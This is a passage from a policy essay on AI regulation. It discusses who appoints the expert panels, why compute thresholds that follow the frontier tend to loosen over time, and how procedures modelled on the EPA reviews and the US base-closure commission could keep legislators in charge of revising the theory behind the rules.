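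### Who controls the experts, and in which direction they push

Frequent technical updates give power to whoever advises on them. Pressure on that advice can come from politicians and from AI developers, who employ many of the people who understand the newest models. The head of the EPA, for example, appoints the independent committee of scientists that advises the agency on air quality (Congressional Research Service, 2007), though the committee has still sharply criticised several of the agency's decisions. In 2018 the EPA announced plans to speed up its reviews and disbanded a specialist panel that had advised on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards*. The EPA finished the particle review in 2020 and left the limits unchanged. In 2024, under the next administration, it cut the yearly limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms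 per cubic metre. A deadline can produce a decision on time but also make it easier to leave out the people who know most about the subject.

The AI Act's scientific panel has a similar weakness, because the Commission appoints the experts who advise it. Letting Parliament choose some of them, for staggered fixed terms, would make the panel harder for the Commission to control. The panel could also publish its advice, with trade secrets removed, before the Commission decides, so outsiders could see where the panel and the Commission disagreed.

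Updates may also run in only one direction. The Competitive Enterprise Institute describes the Clean Air Act as a ratchet that Congress designed to make limits steadily stricter. A compute threshold that follows the frontier would become steadily looser. Some bias may be deliberate, where a mistake in one direction would be far more harmful than one in the other. Otherwise, the regulator should have to calculate the threshold both by following the frontier and by following a fixed capability, and explain its choice. Before raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, it could test a sample of the models about to leave the top tier and individually designate any that proved dangerous.

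### Keeping legislators in charge of the theory

Automatic changes worry people who think that elected representatives should decide who must obey a law. The United States faced a version of this problem with military bases that the armed forces no longer needed but local members of Congress defended. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of closures, and the president could approve it only as a whole. Congress could then reject the list within 45 days, but otherwise the closures went ahead, so no member could save a single base by stalling. Congress rejected none of the four lists between 1991 and 2005.

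This procedure suits recalibration, where legislators have already agreed on the aim and each change has a predictable effect. It is less suitable for theory revision, because replacing training compute with, say, the number of people who depend on a model is a political choice, and silence is a poor way to approve it. It is safer to require a vote for theory revisions and let only numerical changes take effect unless legislators object.

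Legislators could still ignore a failed theory, so the law should also make it hard to avoid the vote. In the EU, it could require the Commission to propose a replacement within six months, although Parliament and the Council could still take years to decide on it. The US Congress has gone further in trade and budget law, using special procedures to guarantee some bills a vote by a fixed date. Either chamber can change its own rules to avoid the vote, but members would have to do so openly.
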